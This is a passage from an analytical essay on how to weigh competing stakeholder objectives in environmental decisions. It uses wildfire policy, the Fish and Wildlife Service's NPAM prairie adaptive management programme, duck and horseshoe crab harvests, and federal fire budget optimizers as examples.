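| Double the timber scores | Let all burn | Selective | Selective | Let all burn |
| Add 1 to every home owner score | Selective | Let all burn | Selective | Let all burn |

The minimax regret choice stays the same under both changes here, but it would also switch to letting all fires burn if the timber scores were more than about 2.7 times as large.

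The companies' choices don't show which scale is right. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that a person's choices reveal what that person prefers, but not whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. If such comparisons are meaningless, so are sums, maximin and minimax regret between groups, and only each group's ranking of the options is left to work with. But Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, every method of combining rankings violates at least one of a short list of modest conditions.

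One reply is that people make such comparisons all the time, and rough ones are often enough. Most people would agree that losing a house is worse than losing a favourite view. In the example, the official adding up the scores only has to judge whether timber companies' scores should count more than 1.33 times as much as everyone else's. John Harsanyi suggested in the 1950s that a fair judge should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone affected. This is a reason to add up everyone's scores, but the judge still has to imagine how much a smoky summer matters to someone with asthma, and two judges may imagine it differently.

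Another reply is to score every group's options on the same range, from 0 for its worst to 1 for its best. The selective policy still has the highest total, about 2.13 to 2 for letting all fires burn. But the winner changes if we remove the option of suppressing every fire, even though that option is no group's favourite and loses under every rule above. Each group then gives 1 to its favourite of the remaining two options and 0 to the other, so letting all fires burn wins by 2 to 1. Equal ranges are best understood as a way of giving groups an equal say, and the result depends on which options are listed.

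Officials cannot avoid deciding how much each group counts by refusing to compare the groups. Liu, Sheppard and colleagues (2011) argue in *Incorporating uncertainty and social values in managing invasive alien species* that supposedly "value-free" analyses give diverse social values a weight of zero. An official who chooses a scale for comparing the groups is also making that decision, and should have to defend it as a decision about fairness.

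### Keeping the objectives separate

A multi-objective MDP postpones this decision. Its reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective, and the model adds up each number separately:

$$\mathbf{V}^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \,\mathbf{R}(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad \mathbf{R} = (R_1, R_2, \dots, R_m)$$

A policy belongs to the Pareto set if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. With the three groups' scores as objectives, the policy of suppressing every fire is not in the set, because all three groups prefer the selective policy. This step doesn't require comparing scores between groups. Two policies remain, and the groups disagree about which is better.

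To choose from the Pareto set, an analyst can multiply each objective by a weight and add up the results. Changing the weights gives different policies, but there may be some that no weights can reach. Suppose three policies have these scores for clean air and habitat:

- Policy A: 1 for clean air, 0 for habitat
- Policy B: 0 for clean air, 1 for habitat
- Policy C: 0.45 for each

Policies A, B and C are all in the Pareto set. If the weights add up to 1, C always scores 0.45, while at least one of A and B always scores 0.5 or more. A weighted sum therefore never selects C, the compromise, whatever weights the stakeholders choose, but maximin would.

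One argument for accepting this is that a coin toss between A and B gives each objective 0.5 on average, which is better than C on both. In general, if no weights favour a policy, some lottery between other policies beats it on every objective, on average. But people who live beside the forest might reasonably refuse the lottery, because the coin is tossed only once and the losing side gets nothing for a century. Switching between A and B every decade would share the losses more evenly, but old trees killed in one decade would not grow back in the next.

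Maximin is also harder to compute in an MDP. Suppose home owners score 1 and timber companies 0 in the first year, and the reverse in the second. Both groups end with a total of 1, but adding up each year's lowest score gives 0. An optimizer that works step by step with a single reward would not account for the two years balancing out. SMAC compares complete policies, so it could search for a maximin policy directly if the surrogate returned a separate total for each group.

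### When people can agree only on limits

Stakeholders may be unable to name exact weights but willing to set limits on them. Minimax regret can then protect against choosing the wrong weights:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_{w \in W} \left[\max_{\pi'} \; w \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} - w \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi}\right]$$

W contains every set of weights within the limits. For each set of weights, the bracket measures how far policy π falls short of the best policy for those weights. The rule selects the policy whose largest shortfall across W is smallest.

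In the fire example, suppose home owners and ecologists each have a weight of 1, and officials agree only that the timber companies' weight is between 1 and 2. Letting all fires burn falls short of the best policy by at most 0.1, when the timber companies' weight is 1. The selective policy falls short by at most 0.2, when their weight is 2, so letting all fires burn is the safer choice. If officials can lower the upper limit to 1.5, the selective policy's worst shortfall drops to 0.05 and it becomes the safer choice. If the upper limit is below 1.33, the selective policy is best for every permitted weight, and officials don't need to narrow the range further.

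This makes the method useful for deciding which questions are worth asking stakeholders. It also lets a group influence the result by insisting on a wide range.

| Method | What stakeholders supply | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Scores for each policy | How much each group's scores count |
| Maximin | Scores with a common scale and zero | Whether the worst-off group should always come first |
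| Minimax regret between groups | Scores with comparable differences | Which policies are on the list |
| Majority vote | A first choice | Who gets a vote |
| Pareto set | Objectives and a way to measure each | Which of the remaining policies to adopt |
| Minimax regret over weights | Upper and lower limits | Whose limits to use if groups dispute them |

### Trade-offs in thinning and burning forests

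Several studies of fuel treatment, which means thinning or burning a forest to reduce later fires, show managers the trade-offs between objectives. *Multi-objective optimization to evaluate tradeoffs among forest ecosystem services* (Schroder, Toth and colleagues, 2016) compared fire hazard, spotted owl habitat and sediment in streams in the Deschutes National Forest. It found that well-placed treatments could greatly reduce fire hazard without losing any owl habitat, but would wash more sediment into streams in the short term. In the longer term, the model predicted that wildfires would cause 30 to 50 percent more sediment and habitat loss in areas without treatment.

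Careful placement could satisfy both sides there, so they would have had little need to argue about how many owls a safer forest is worth. The remaining dispute was about water, and its size may also change over time. Kullman's *Measuring Conflict Among Objective Functions in Multi-Objective Optimization* proposes a measure of how strongly two objectives conflict and applies it to the Deschutes under three climate scenarios.

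A set of good compromises can be too large for people to use. The appendix to Schroder (2013), *Optimizing forest management in consideration of environmental regulations*, maps eight treatment plans for one part of the Deschutes, with solution numbers as high as 399. People at a public meeting could not compare hundreds of maps, so someone has to pick a few to show, and that choice can affect the outcome.

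The locations of different problems and resources can limit how many goals any plan can meet together. Ager, Day and Vogler (2016) found this limit in a large restoration programme in the western United States.

The conflict can also depend on how ambitious the goals are. *Going slow to go fast* (Manley, Bistritz and colleagues, 2025) compared two plans for 978,000 hectares of the central Sierra Nevada. The fire plan aimed to make fires burn at low severity. The ecosystem plan aimed to improve as many as possible of five "pillars": forest resilience, fire dynamics, fire-adapted communities, carbon and biodiversity. For each plan, an optimizer chose places to treat until 50 percent, and then 75 percent, of each part of the landscape was in good condition by that plan's own standard.

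| | Fire plan | Ecosystem plan | Land in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated for the 50% target | 150,407 ha | 327,157 ha | 63,838 ha |
| Treated for the 75% target | 330,857 ha | 491,449 ha | 252,326 ha |
| Low-severity fire score, initially −0.35 | 0.34 | 0.21 | |
| Ecosystem score, initially −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 | |
| Carbon score, initially 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.11 | |

The scores run from −1 to 1, and those in the table are for the 75 percent target. At the lower target, the plans mostly used different land, so a manager with enough money could carry out much of both. That would mean treating about 414,000 hectares, nearly half the forest. At the higher target, about three quarters of the land in the fire plan was also in the ecosystem plan. This overlap creates conflict because the treatments differ. The fire plan thins moderate and dense canopy to 25–40 percent cover, while the ecosystem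 plan thins only the densest stands, less heavily, and keeps the large trees.

The ecosystem score is a simple average of the five pillars. Two of them, fire dynamics and fire-adapted communities, are directly about fire, so fire has at least two fifths of the weight even in this score. Manley and colleagues also assigned the effects of treatment by rule instead of simulating them. The carbon result, for example, follows partly from assuming that fire-focused thinning reduces carbon and ecosystem-focused thinning does not. They present the results as instructive, not predictive.

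### When no one person can choose for everyone

The rules so far assume somebody has the authority to impose the result. Thompson models a case without such a person, in which a manager and a neighbour own adjoining properties that share a generic invasive species. Each property starts with 150 individuals and can support 600. Every year for 20 years, each owner removes none, half or all of the individuals on their own land, at $10 per individual, and some of the remaining population then spreads across the boundary.

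Thompson compared two methods of advising a manager and a neighbouring owner. The manager wants few invaders and low costs. The neighbour is an environmentalist with the same goals, a hobbyist who enjoys catching the invaders, or a profiteer who sells each one for $200. Multi-criteria analysis finds each owner's best action, assuming the other's three options are equally likely. Game theory looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions from which neither owner would gain by switching alone.

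Multi-criteria analysis and game theory sometimes led to different advice. With a weight of 4 on the final population and 1 on cost, the advice to the manager from multi-criteria analysis was to remove all the invaders. But if the neighbour was an environmentalist or hobbyist who gave cost at least as much weight as their other goal, the equilibrium was for both to do nothing, because the manager would otherwise keep paying to remove invaders that arrived from next door. The profiteer always removed half, presumably because removing all of them would end the income.

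Thompson reports that the manager and the environmentalist both remove everything when both put the population first, and concludes that every equilibrium in the study was Pareto optimal. But the published equations seem to allow a second, worse equilibrium in this case, in which neither acts. Each owner's payoff is about −7 if both remove everything, −28 if neither does anything, and −35 if that owner removes everything alone. Neither would want to start alone, so both could keep doing nothing even though they agree completely on the goal. To avoid this, they would need a binding agreement or some other assurance that both will act, but they would not need to adjust the weights within their shared objective.

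Thompson chose the weights, and no real owners took part. Changing the growth rate, spread, cost and revenue across 5,760 combinations did not significantly change the solutions. The form of the utility function probably matters more. It uses logarithms, so the first $1,000 of spending lowers the manager's utility by 6.9 and the next $1,000 by only 0.7. This favours either doing nothing or doing as much as possible.

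The dissertation's study of flowering rush, an invasive water plant in the Columbia River, has one objective and no rival decision makers. Thompson simulated ten years of work on 40 miles of river below McNary Dam, with crews spending 20, 40 or 60 hours a week searching for the plant and pulling it out. After talking with local managers, the modellers chose to minimize overall infestation. Putting more effort into removal than into monitoring worked better. Concentrating on heavily invaded stretches and using sightings from the public helped against a new invasion, while fixed locations worked better for an established one. The plans that controlled the plant best often gave less accurate estimates of how the system worked, so a manager who also valued learning would face a trade-off that the single objective does not include.

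Even a single agency may need to act in different places to meet different goals. In Thompson's simulation of rusty crayfish in Oregon's John Day River, trapping where crayfish were most abundant reduced their total number most, but trapping at the downstream edge of the invasion was key to keeping them out of the Columbia.

Another problem with wildfire is that nobody knows the probabilities. Johnson, Ager and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Testing Wildfire Risk Decision-Making in the Face of Deep Uncertainty*, modelled an area of 815 square kilometres near Eugene, Oregon. From 1985 to 2006, the largest fire there covered 43 hectares. In 2020, a fire of more than 65,000 hectares came close to the area. An average over past fires would be a poor guide to future fires there, and people who disagree about the chance of another huge fire cannot agree on a policy's expected value.

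Johnson and colleagues simulated hundreds of possible futures from 2007 to 2056, combining climate, fire, plant growth, new housing and landowners' decisions. They based the landowners' behaviour on a survey of local owners and worked with regional experts and practitioners on the treatments. They found that the cost of treatment weakened owners' response to signs of rising risk, so a plan that relies on owners to react may achieve less than expected. The model is for exploring plans, not selecting one. To choose a single plan, someone could apply maximin or minimax regret to the futures instead of to the groups, but would then have to decide how seriously to take the worst future. The survey describes what owners do with their land, not how they think everyone's interests should be weighed.

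### Learning the groups' weights from their choices

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to find the groups and their weights automatically. Each person compares pairs of trajectories. For each pair, they say which is better overall and which is better by each named value, such as safety or comfort. The program then repeats these steps:

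1. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall choices.
2. It adjusts one reward function for each value, shared by everyone, and a set of weights for each group.
3. It improves a policy that can adapt to any group's weights.
4. It generates new trajectories with that policy and asks people to compare them.

The method separates disagreement about what a value means from disagreement about how much it matters. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume a near-consensus on meaning, so that people mostly agree on what counts as safe, for instance, and differ on how much safety matters. This assumption may be optimistic for forests, because the people who drew maps of cause and effect in central Oregon disagreed about whether a planned burn helps or harms wildlife.

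Both tests use simulated people instead of real stakeholders. One simulates firefighters in a burning building, who balance professional practice against saving lives regardless of the consequences. It has 400 states, five actions and 15 simulated people, three for each of five sets of weights. The other simulates a car that balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort, with 28 simulated people and 14 sets of weights. The researchers generated every comparison from these known weights and set aside half of the initial comparisons for testing.

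In the firefighter test, the learned groups predicted 96.8 percent of people's overall comparisons, compared with 92.2 percent for an earlier method. The program found four or five groups, close to the true five. In the car test, it predicted 90.8 percent of comparisons but found only four to six groups, although there were 14 sets of weights. Combining similar people makes the result easier to use but can hide a minority's preferences. Even with accurate predictions, only 47.1 percent of the groups' policies in the firefighter test were exactly on the true Pareto front, although the rest were generally close.

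The simulated people all judged trajectories by a weighted sum, and each of their favourite policies can be reached with some set of weights. The tests therefore don't show what would happen with someone who wants a compromise like policy C, or who regards an action as forbidden. The researchers list more complex value systems as future work and say they have tried the framework on real data only for one-off decisions.

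Each person's weights add up to 1, so they show how important smoke is to someone relative to habitat, but not whether that person cares more about the forest than a neighbour does. The program computes a separate policy for each group, so a land manager would still have to choose among them.

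## Where computed recommendations are used: prairies, reeds and wildlife harvests

The US Fish and Wildlife Service owns its prairies in the northern Great Plains and its staff agreed on a goal for them, so it did not have to choose between rival groups' policies. Its Native Prairie Adaptive Management programme (NPAM) has sent refuge managers a computed recommendation for each enrolled site every year since 2010.

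An earlier goal helped cause the invasion that NPAM is meant to reverse. According to *Plant Community Composition Following Adaptive Management* (Coleman, DeKeyser and colleagues, 2025), the Service managed these prairies to produce waterfowl from about the 1930s to the 1990s. Waterfowl nest most densely in tall, thick vegetation, so managers suppressed fire and allowed only light, infrequent grazing. Smooth brome and Kentucky bluegrass spread on the undisturbed ground and now make up more than half the plant cover on the Service's prairies in the region.

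Managers broadly agreed that they should bring back fire and grazing, but not on which to use where. Each refuge had been experimenting on its own, with little scientific rigour. In 2006, 30 specialists met for two days and found major gaps in knowledge of how to control brome. NPAM pools the results from all the refuges, so that a burn in Montana can inform a decision in South Dakota.

### Describing a prairie in 112 states

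Every summer, staff survey each site along 25-metre strips, recording the dominant type of plant in each of a strip's 50 segments. The results place the site in one of 16 vegetation states, which combine the four bands of native cover with four categories of invader: mostly brome, mostly bluegrass, a mixture of the two, or something else.

A Markov model uses only the present state, so Gannon and colleagues had to build the site's history into that state. They did this with a defoliation index, where defoliation means removing leaves by burning, grazing or haying:

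$$D = w \times n$$

Here n is the number of the past seven years in which the site had any such treatment, and the weight w falls from 0.95 one year after the latest treatment to 0.50 after four years and 0.05 after seven. A site grazed last year and burned four years ago scores 2 × 0.95 = 1.9, just inside the "low" category. Treatment in a third year of the seven would raise the score to 2.9, or "medium". Combining this index with the time since the last treatment gives seven defoliation states, for a total of 16 × 7 = 112 states.

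The mixed-grass actions are rest, grazing, burning, or both grazing and burning. In the wetter tallgrass prairie to the east, most of the dominant native grasses grow in warm weather, while brome and bluegrass grow in spring and autumn. There is therefore a window when fire can hurt the invaders and largely spare the natives. The tallgrass actions are rest, burning within this window, grazing within it, and treating the site at some other time.

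### Competing models from expert judgment

The team asked managers what made the yearly decision difficult, and turned their main disagreements into separate models.

| Model | Prediction | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every kind of burning or grazing works equally well, and better than rest | Both |
| 2 | The best treatment depends on which invader dominates | Both |
| 3 | As model 2, but frequent recent treatment makes further treatment more effective and rest less harmful | Both |
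| 4 | As model 3, but treatment works less well as invasion increases, and no better than rest on badly invaded sites | Both |
| 5 | As model 3, but grazing in the window works as well as burning where brome dominates | Tallgrass |
| 6 | As model 3, but treatment outside the window is no better than rest | Tallgrass |

Each model needs a probability for every possible change of vegetation state, under every action and level of past treatment. There were no suitable data, so one expert supplied predictions for mixed-grass prairie and another for tallgrass. For each of 64 combinations of starting condition and treatment, each expert distributed 100 points among the possible levels of native cover the next year. The experts found it hard to predict which invader would dominate, so the team calculated those probabilities from rules.

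The experts' answers described model 3. The team then adjusted those answers to fit the other hypotheses, so all four mixed-grass models depend on one person's judgment of how strongly prairie responds to treatment. If that person was too optimistic about burning in general, comparing the models might not reveal it.

### One year's reweighting

The programme gives each model a weight, which measures how much the team believes it. All the models for a prairie type started with equal weights. After each survey, the program looks up the probability that each model had given to the change that staff observed at each site, allowing for sampling error in the survey. It takes the median of these probabilities across the sites, L, and updates the weight w by Bayes' theorem:

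$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i L_i}{\sum_j w_j L_j}$$

The mixed-grass update for 2011–12 used 79 sites:

| Model | Weight in 2011 | Median probability of what happened | Product | Weight in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | 0.141 | 0.0466 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.195 | 0.104 | 0.0204 | 0.164 |
| 3 | 0.226 | 0.115 | 0.0259 | 0.208 |
| 4 | 0.248 | 0.127 | 0.0315 | 0.253 |

The four products add up to 0.1244. Dividing 0.0466 by that total gives 0.375, the new weight for model 1.

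Model 1's weight started at 0.25 in 2009 and rose every year. It is the simplest of the four models and assumes that the choice between burning and grazing makes no difference. The choice may still matter, because the other models may have the right structure but the wrong parameter values. The weights also measure only the models' relative performance. Model 1's median probability fell from 0.206 in the first update to 0.141 in the third, and the other three models declined as well. Guessing all 16 vegetation states with equal probability would score 0.0625, so Model 1 did only about twice as well as guessing.

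Using the median makes learning very slow. One year of data raised the odds of model 1 over model 2 by 35 percent, and at that pace model 1 would need about 26 more years to reach a weight of 0.95. If the team had counted each site as separate evidence, and every site had favoured model 1 by the ratio in the table, one year would have multiplied the odds by about 16 billion. Gannon and colleagues chose the more cautious median method because they had little experience of the models' predictions and did not want a few surprising sites to cause large shifts. They planned to switch to site-by-site updating once field data had replaced the expert's numbers.

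### From weights to a recommendation

The optimizer maximizes discounted utility, using the biologists' scores for native cover and cost. For mixed-grass prairie it solves this equation:

$$V(S,\mathbf{w}) = \max_a \sum_{S'} p(S' \mid S,a,\mathbf{w})\left[u(S,S',a) + \lambda V(S',\mathbf{w}')\right]$$

S is the site's state, **w** the set of model weights, u the utility and λ the discount factor. The probability p is an average over the models, weighted by **w**. The program starts 1,000 years in the future and works backwards until the best action for each state stops changing.

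The weights appear inside V because the program also predicts how they will change. Suppose burning and grazing offer the same utility next year, but the models predict the same result from grazing and different results from burning. The optimizer then recommends burning, because the outcome will help show which model is right and improve later decisions. Gannon and colleagues call this active adaptive management and think NPAM may be its first use in practical conservation.

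The computation took 49 hours and produced a table of 18,480 recommendations, one for every combination of 112 states and 165 sets of weights. The same method would have taken too long for tallgrass, which had six models, so the team used a passive version that treats the current weights as fixed and recomputes the policy after each update.

In the 2012 table, a site with 50 percent native cover and no treatment for at least five years should be grazed if brome dominates and burned if bluegrass does. The table stores weights only in steps of 0.125, and the 2011 and 2012 weights both round to 0.375, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.25. A year of surveys at 79 sites therefore changed the team's beliefs slightly but left the mixed-grass policy unchanged.

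### When a recommended burn does not happen

A manager may accept the advice to burn and then have no crew, or no day with suitable weather. Gannon and colleagues asked the managers of every site to estimate how often, in a typical year, they would carry out each recommendation and what they would do otherwise. The team averaged the answers in a way that kept refuges with many sites from dominating. These are the results for mixed-grass prairie, in percent:

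| Recommendation | Rest | Graze | Burn | Burn and graze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 92 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Graze | 10 | 81 | 6 | 4 |
| Burn | 15 | 18 | **61** | 6 |
| Burn and graze | 12 | 25 | 13 | 49 |
| Burn, if treated the year before | 38 | 45 | **15** | 1 |

In tallgrass prairie, managers expected to carry out a recommended burn within the window 48 percent of the time. The last row of the table accounts for recently grazed or burned sites, which may not have enough dry grass to carry a fire. The science team reduced the chance of a burn on such sites by an estimated three quarters in mixed-grass prairie and one quarter in tallgrass, where plants grow back faster.

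This partial controllability can change the best advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a site has a 70 percent chance of improving after a burn, with or without grazing, 40 percent after grazing alone and 10 percent after rest. Averaging over what managers will actually do gives these chances of improvement:

| | Recommend burning | Recommend grazing |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment the year before | 56% | 40% |
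| Treated the year before | 34% | 37% |

Burning is the better treatment in both rows. But on a recently treated site the better recommendation is to graze, because the site will probably be rested or grazed even if burning is recommended.

The published formula handles the effect on the grass in this way but not the cost. It uses the utility of the recommended action even when managers carry out another one. Suppose a site stays at 45–60 percent native cover and managers rest it for a year instead of burning it as recommended. The formula scores that year 0.64, the figure for burning, although the Service saved the money and the biologists' score for rest is 0.75. If the program follows the formula as printed, it slightly underrates expensive treatments that managers often don't carry out.

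### How widely the Service uses it

Managers enrolled 120 sites in the Native Prairie Adaptive Management program (NPAM) in 2010. By 2017 there were 128, at 20 refuges or groups of refuges in four states (Moore, Gannon and Shaffer, 2018, *NPAM predictive model improvements and piloting NPAM on partner lands*). A web-based program, described in *A decision support tool for adaptive management of native prairie ecosystems* (2016), runs the analysis, so the staff who enter the data and read the advice need no technical training. NPAM covers more than 10,000 acres (about 4,000 hectares). That is an achievement for a computed policy, but it is only about 4 percent of the 100,000 hectares or more of prairie that the Service manages in the region.

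The recommendations are advisory, and managers consider each one along with whatever else they know about the site. The elicited percentages are forecasts of how often managers would follow the advice. A manager may depart from a recommendation because they disagree with it or because of circumstances such as a wet spring. Gannon and colleagues planned to compare the forecasts with the treatment records as these accumulated. The comparison would show how far off the forecasts were, but it would not separate these two reasons unless managers also recorded why they departed from the advice.

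The programme still learns when managers depart from the recommendation, because the update uses the treatment they carried out. Timing causes more trouble, because the survey can't measure the full effect of a treatment if cattle are still grazing when staff survey the plants, or arrive afterwards. In tallgrass prairie, the team left all autumn treatments out of the update because it couldn't reliably tell when the autumn window opened and closed, and wasn't sure that there was one.

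Moore and colleagues later began to replace the experts' numbers by fitting versions of the competing models to field data from 2010 to 2016. But some combinations of treatment and condition had rarely occurred, and one had been observed only once. They therefore proposed averaging the experts' numbers with the estimates from field data, giving the experts more weight where data were scarce. The experts' influence would then shrink as the surveys continued.

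Some basic questions have stayed open much longer. The supplement to *Crisis on the Prairies Revisited* (Gannon, Grant and colleagues, 2024), a review of 14 years of the programme, lists as work in progress whether grazing intensity matters and whether the response to treatment depends on rainfall, soil and climate. NPAM counts light and heavy grazing as the same action, which made the model small enough to solve but could hide a treatment that works among others that don't.

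### What happened to the prairies

In their 2024 review, Gannon and colleagues confirm that invasive plants, especially brome and bluegrass, continue to degrade the Service's prairies. They think the programme has greatly improved understanding of how to restore the prairies, and they are more hopeful than before, but they expect success over "many decades". The invasion had taken decades, and the programme's designers had similarly warned in 2013 that restoration might take as long or longer.

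Staff surveys showed native plants increasing at enrolled sites between 2010 and 2016, according to earlier work that Coleman and colleagues cite. Coleman's team examined 30 enrolled sites in North and South Dakota in more detail, recording individual species in permanent plots in 2012 and 2020.

| Measure | Change from 2012 to 2020 |
|---|---|
| Native plants' share of cover | No clear change |
| Number of native species | No clear change |
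| Floristic quality | Up |
| Kentucky bluegrass | Down |
| Smooth brome | Up |
| Sweetclover, another introduced plant | Up |
| Native cool-season grasses | Down |
| Shrubs | Up |

Floristic quality, an index that gives more weight to native species that survive only on intact land, rose although the number of native species did not. This suggests that more sensitive species replaced some hardy ones. The programme's objective does not measure this change, because it includes only native cover and cost.

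The decline in native cool-season grasses may be a side effect of the treatments. Many native grasses in mixed-grass prairie grow at the same time as brome and bluegrass, so burning or grazing timed to harm the invaders can harm the natives too. Western wheatgrass and green needlegrass, two natives that the Service had identified in advance as sensitive to management, both declined.

These results don't show what NPAM itself achieved, because all 30 sites were in the programme and there was no untreated group. Weather over the eight years could explain some of the changes. The team also made 21 comparisons, so about one would be expected to be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. The increase in brome (p = 0.04) is therefore less certain than the decrease in bluegrass (p < 0.01).

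Coleman and colleagues also cite evidence that enrolled prairies with more frequent burns had more native species and less brome. If fire is the cause, the most useful treatment is burning, which managers often expected to be unable to carry out, and more crews might help more than a better optimizer. The Service is now revising its recommendations for tallgrass sites in light of recent research.

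### Other land managers: tallgrass and reeds

A separate project covers tallgrass prairie belonging to several organisations. Managers and scientists from different agencies formed it in 2007, and since 2008 it has included about 13,000 acres in 152 units, according to the Conservation Gateway, a website for conservation practitioners. Its objectives are probably those listed in Vacek and Dixon's slides, *Adaptive Approaches to Managing Prairies on Conservation Lands*: to increase native cover, maintain or improve native diversity, and limit woody plants. These are broader than NPAM's goal, although all the participants still wanted healthier native prairie.

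Ahlering, Carlson and colleagues (2020) reported in *Cooperatively improving tallgrass prairie with adaptive management* that, after nine years, native cover had increased on low-quality sites and burning had worked best. To their surprise, sites that started in poor condition were less likely to improve if managers grazed them. The gains on poor sites count against the idea in NPAM's model 4 that badly invaded prairie is beyond help. Part of the gain could be a statistical effect, since sites that look worst in one survey tend to look somewhat better in the next even if nothing has changed.

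Ahlering and colleagues attribute the project's survival mostly to organisation. It began with a long in-person workshop and had standard survey methods, a central database, stable leadership and regular deadline reminders. They note that successful adaptive management projects remain uncommon.

The Phragmites Adaptive Management Framework uses a similar yearly cycle to control the invasive common reed around the Great Lakes. Agencies and private landowners in the United States and Canada can take part. Participants survey their reeds, receive a recommendation, and report what they did. Its goal is effective control at low cost, and people who join have largely accepted that goal already. Landowners who value the reeds as a screen or as shelter for birds have little reason to enrol, so the data will not include their objections.

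### Duck seasons

On refuges, the people who make the decisions use computed policies as advice. Such policies also inform duck hunting regulations, which bind everyone. The Fish and Wildlife Service adopted adaptive harvest management in 1995, and Gannon and colleagues take their term "passive" from a 1997 paper on mallard harvests under that system.

The method for mid-continent mallards resembles NPAM's. The state includes the number of mallards and the number of ponds on the Canadian prairies, where many mallards breed. The actions are a few packages of season lengths and bag limits, from closed to liberal. Four models covered the combinations of answers to two disputed questions: whether hunting deaths add to natural deaths or partly replace them, and how strongly crowding reduces breeding. All four started with equal weights, which have since shifted in response to yearly duck counts.

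The objective is to maximize the mallard harvest over the long term, but harvested birds count for less when the population is likely to fall below a goal of about 8.5 million. If the expected population is 6.8 million, or 80 percent of the goal, a harvest of one million mallards counts as 800,000. The formula therefore includes conservation without giving it a separate weight. This suits a dispute in which the main parties want both ducks and hunting to continue. Someone who opposes hunting altogether would reject the objective, because living ducks count only toward future harvests and the population goal.

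The Service sets the outer limits of the season and the states choose their own seasons within them, so the computed policy has a fixed place in an existing legal process. Hunters and officials can argue about the models and the goal before anyone knows next year's count, which makes it harder for either side to change the rules to suit a particular season.

### Horseshoe crabs and red knots

The conflict is much sharper in Delaware Bay, where fishers catch horseshoe crabs as bait for eels and whelks. Each May, red knots stop at the bay on their way from South America to the Arctic and feed on the crabs' eggs. The knots declined steeply after heavy crab harvests in the 1990s, and the US government listed this subspecies as threatened in 2014.

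The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission, through which the coastal states manage the fishery, adopted an optimization framework in 2012 to maximize the crab harvest while leaving enough food for the birds. In the original reward, harvesting female crabs had no value unless there were at least 81,900 red knots or the number of female crabs had reached 80 percent of what the bay could support. Neither threshold was met, so the framework recommended harvesting only males, up to 500,000 a year, and the commission followed this recommendation from 2013 to 2022. Both sides could accept this because fishers had some bait and the females stayed in the water to lay eggs.

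A threshold like this makes the policy change abruptly. The reward gives a female crab no value as bait when there are 81,899 knots and full value when there are 81,900. In 2022 the commission accepted a revised framework, with new models of both species and a reward that changes gradually as their numbers rise. The revision also replaced the ageing optimization software, which NPAM had used too.

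For the 2023 season, the revised framework recommended a harvest of 125,000 females, a small share of a population that scientists estimated in the millions. Tens of thousands of people sent comments, most of them opposing the recommendation. The commission allowed a harvest of 475,000 males and no females, and said this was a precaution because of public concern about the red knot. It allowed no harvest of females in the following seasons either.

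Part of the dispute was factual. Critics argued that the link between crab numbers and the birds' survival was too weak in the new model, and that its estimates of the crab population were unreliable. But many people who wrote in wanted a ban on killing egg-laying female crabs for bait while the birds remained threatened, even if the expected loss of birds was small, and the formula had no term for that view.

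The commission kept the formula and overruled the result, which was quicker and probably more honest than changing the reward until the optimizer recommended harvesting no females. But the published objective no longer describes what the commission is trying to do, so fishers cannot tell from it what would reopen the harvest of females. In 2024 the commission brought fishers, conservationists and scientists together to reconsider the goals, and in 2025 it gave itself the option of setting male-only harvests for several years at a time.

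## Whether wildfire agencies have used optimized policies

None of the Deschutes papers reports that the Forest Service used a computed fire policy. *Letting wildfires burn*, a thesis that simulated the same part of the forest, offers its analysis as a framework for future decisions about when to suppress a fire. McGregor and colleagues describe no negotiation over their policies either. Someone in the agency may still have consulted the results without writing about it. But a manager would have had trouble trying one of the 2017 policies, because the paper does not give the policies' thresholds.

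Wildfire agencies have tried other kinds of optimizers. Five federal agencies worked on one for their budgets for more than a decade and then dropped it. The Los Angeles County Fire Department used one every day to place its engines.

### A budget optimizer for five agencies

Donovan and Brown's *An Alternative Incentive Structure for Wildfire Management on National Forest Land* describes a Forest Service budget model, the National Fire Management Analysis System, that replayed historical fires under different strategies. Its stated purpose was to minimize cost plus net value change, the same sum that Houtman's team later applied to the Deschutes. But the model covered only spending before a fire breaks out, such as buying engines. The money for fighting fires came from a separate account with no limit fixed in advance.

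In 2002 the agencies began work on a common replacement, Fire Program Analysis (FPA), after Congress asked for a single process for planning and budgeting, according to the agencies' *FPA Overview*. Wildfire Today describes the aim as moving money from places with few fires to underfunded places with many. The agencies paid Douglas Rideout, a forest economist, to develop the model.

The first version was a true optimizer. For a given budget, it looked for the mix of engines, crews and aircraft whose first response to fires would protect the most land, with each acre weighted by how important it was to keep fire out. Local fire and resource specialists supplied the weights. If they gave a town's watershed a weight of 5 and open range a weight of 1, saving 100 acres of watershed counted as much as saving 500 acres of range. Such weights also help determine where the money goes, so local experts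 would have had a reason to rate their own land highly.

When the first module was nearly complete, the two departments that run the agencies ordered a review. According to the FPA Management Review Team (2006), scientists who met in December 2005 identified several critical issues with the model. The management team, which included a state forester and people from four of the five agencies, still endorsed the goal of planning across agency boundaries. The agencies then rebuilt FPA around simulations of how each option would perform on several measures. They compared options nationally using goal programming, which sets a target for each measure and looks for the plan with the smallest weighted shortfall, so somebody still had to set the weights.

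In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined FPA's new design and found that it had little ability to project the effects of fuel treatment and firefighting strategies over time. Officials therefore could not use it to find out whether fighting fewer fires now would save money later, the question the Deschutes simulator was built to answer.

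The agencies retired FPA in 2015. The official notice, Forests and Rangelands' *Fire Program Analysis (FPA)* (2015), gives no reason. Denver Gazette's *Turf wars foil $50 million federal firefighting coordination program* blames rivalry between the agencies, drawing on an official who had retired from the Park Service's fire program in 2007. This explanation is plausible because people who support efficient budgets in general may object once a model shows which offices would lose money. But one newspaper account is not conclusive, and FPA also had real scientific problems. The same article reports that a later Fish and Wildlife Service program still did not determine budget decisions, and that the Park Service had stopped funding a similar one.

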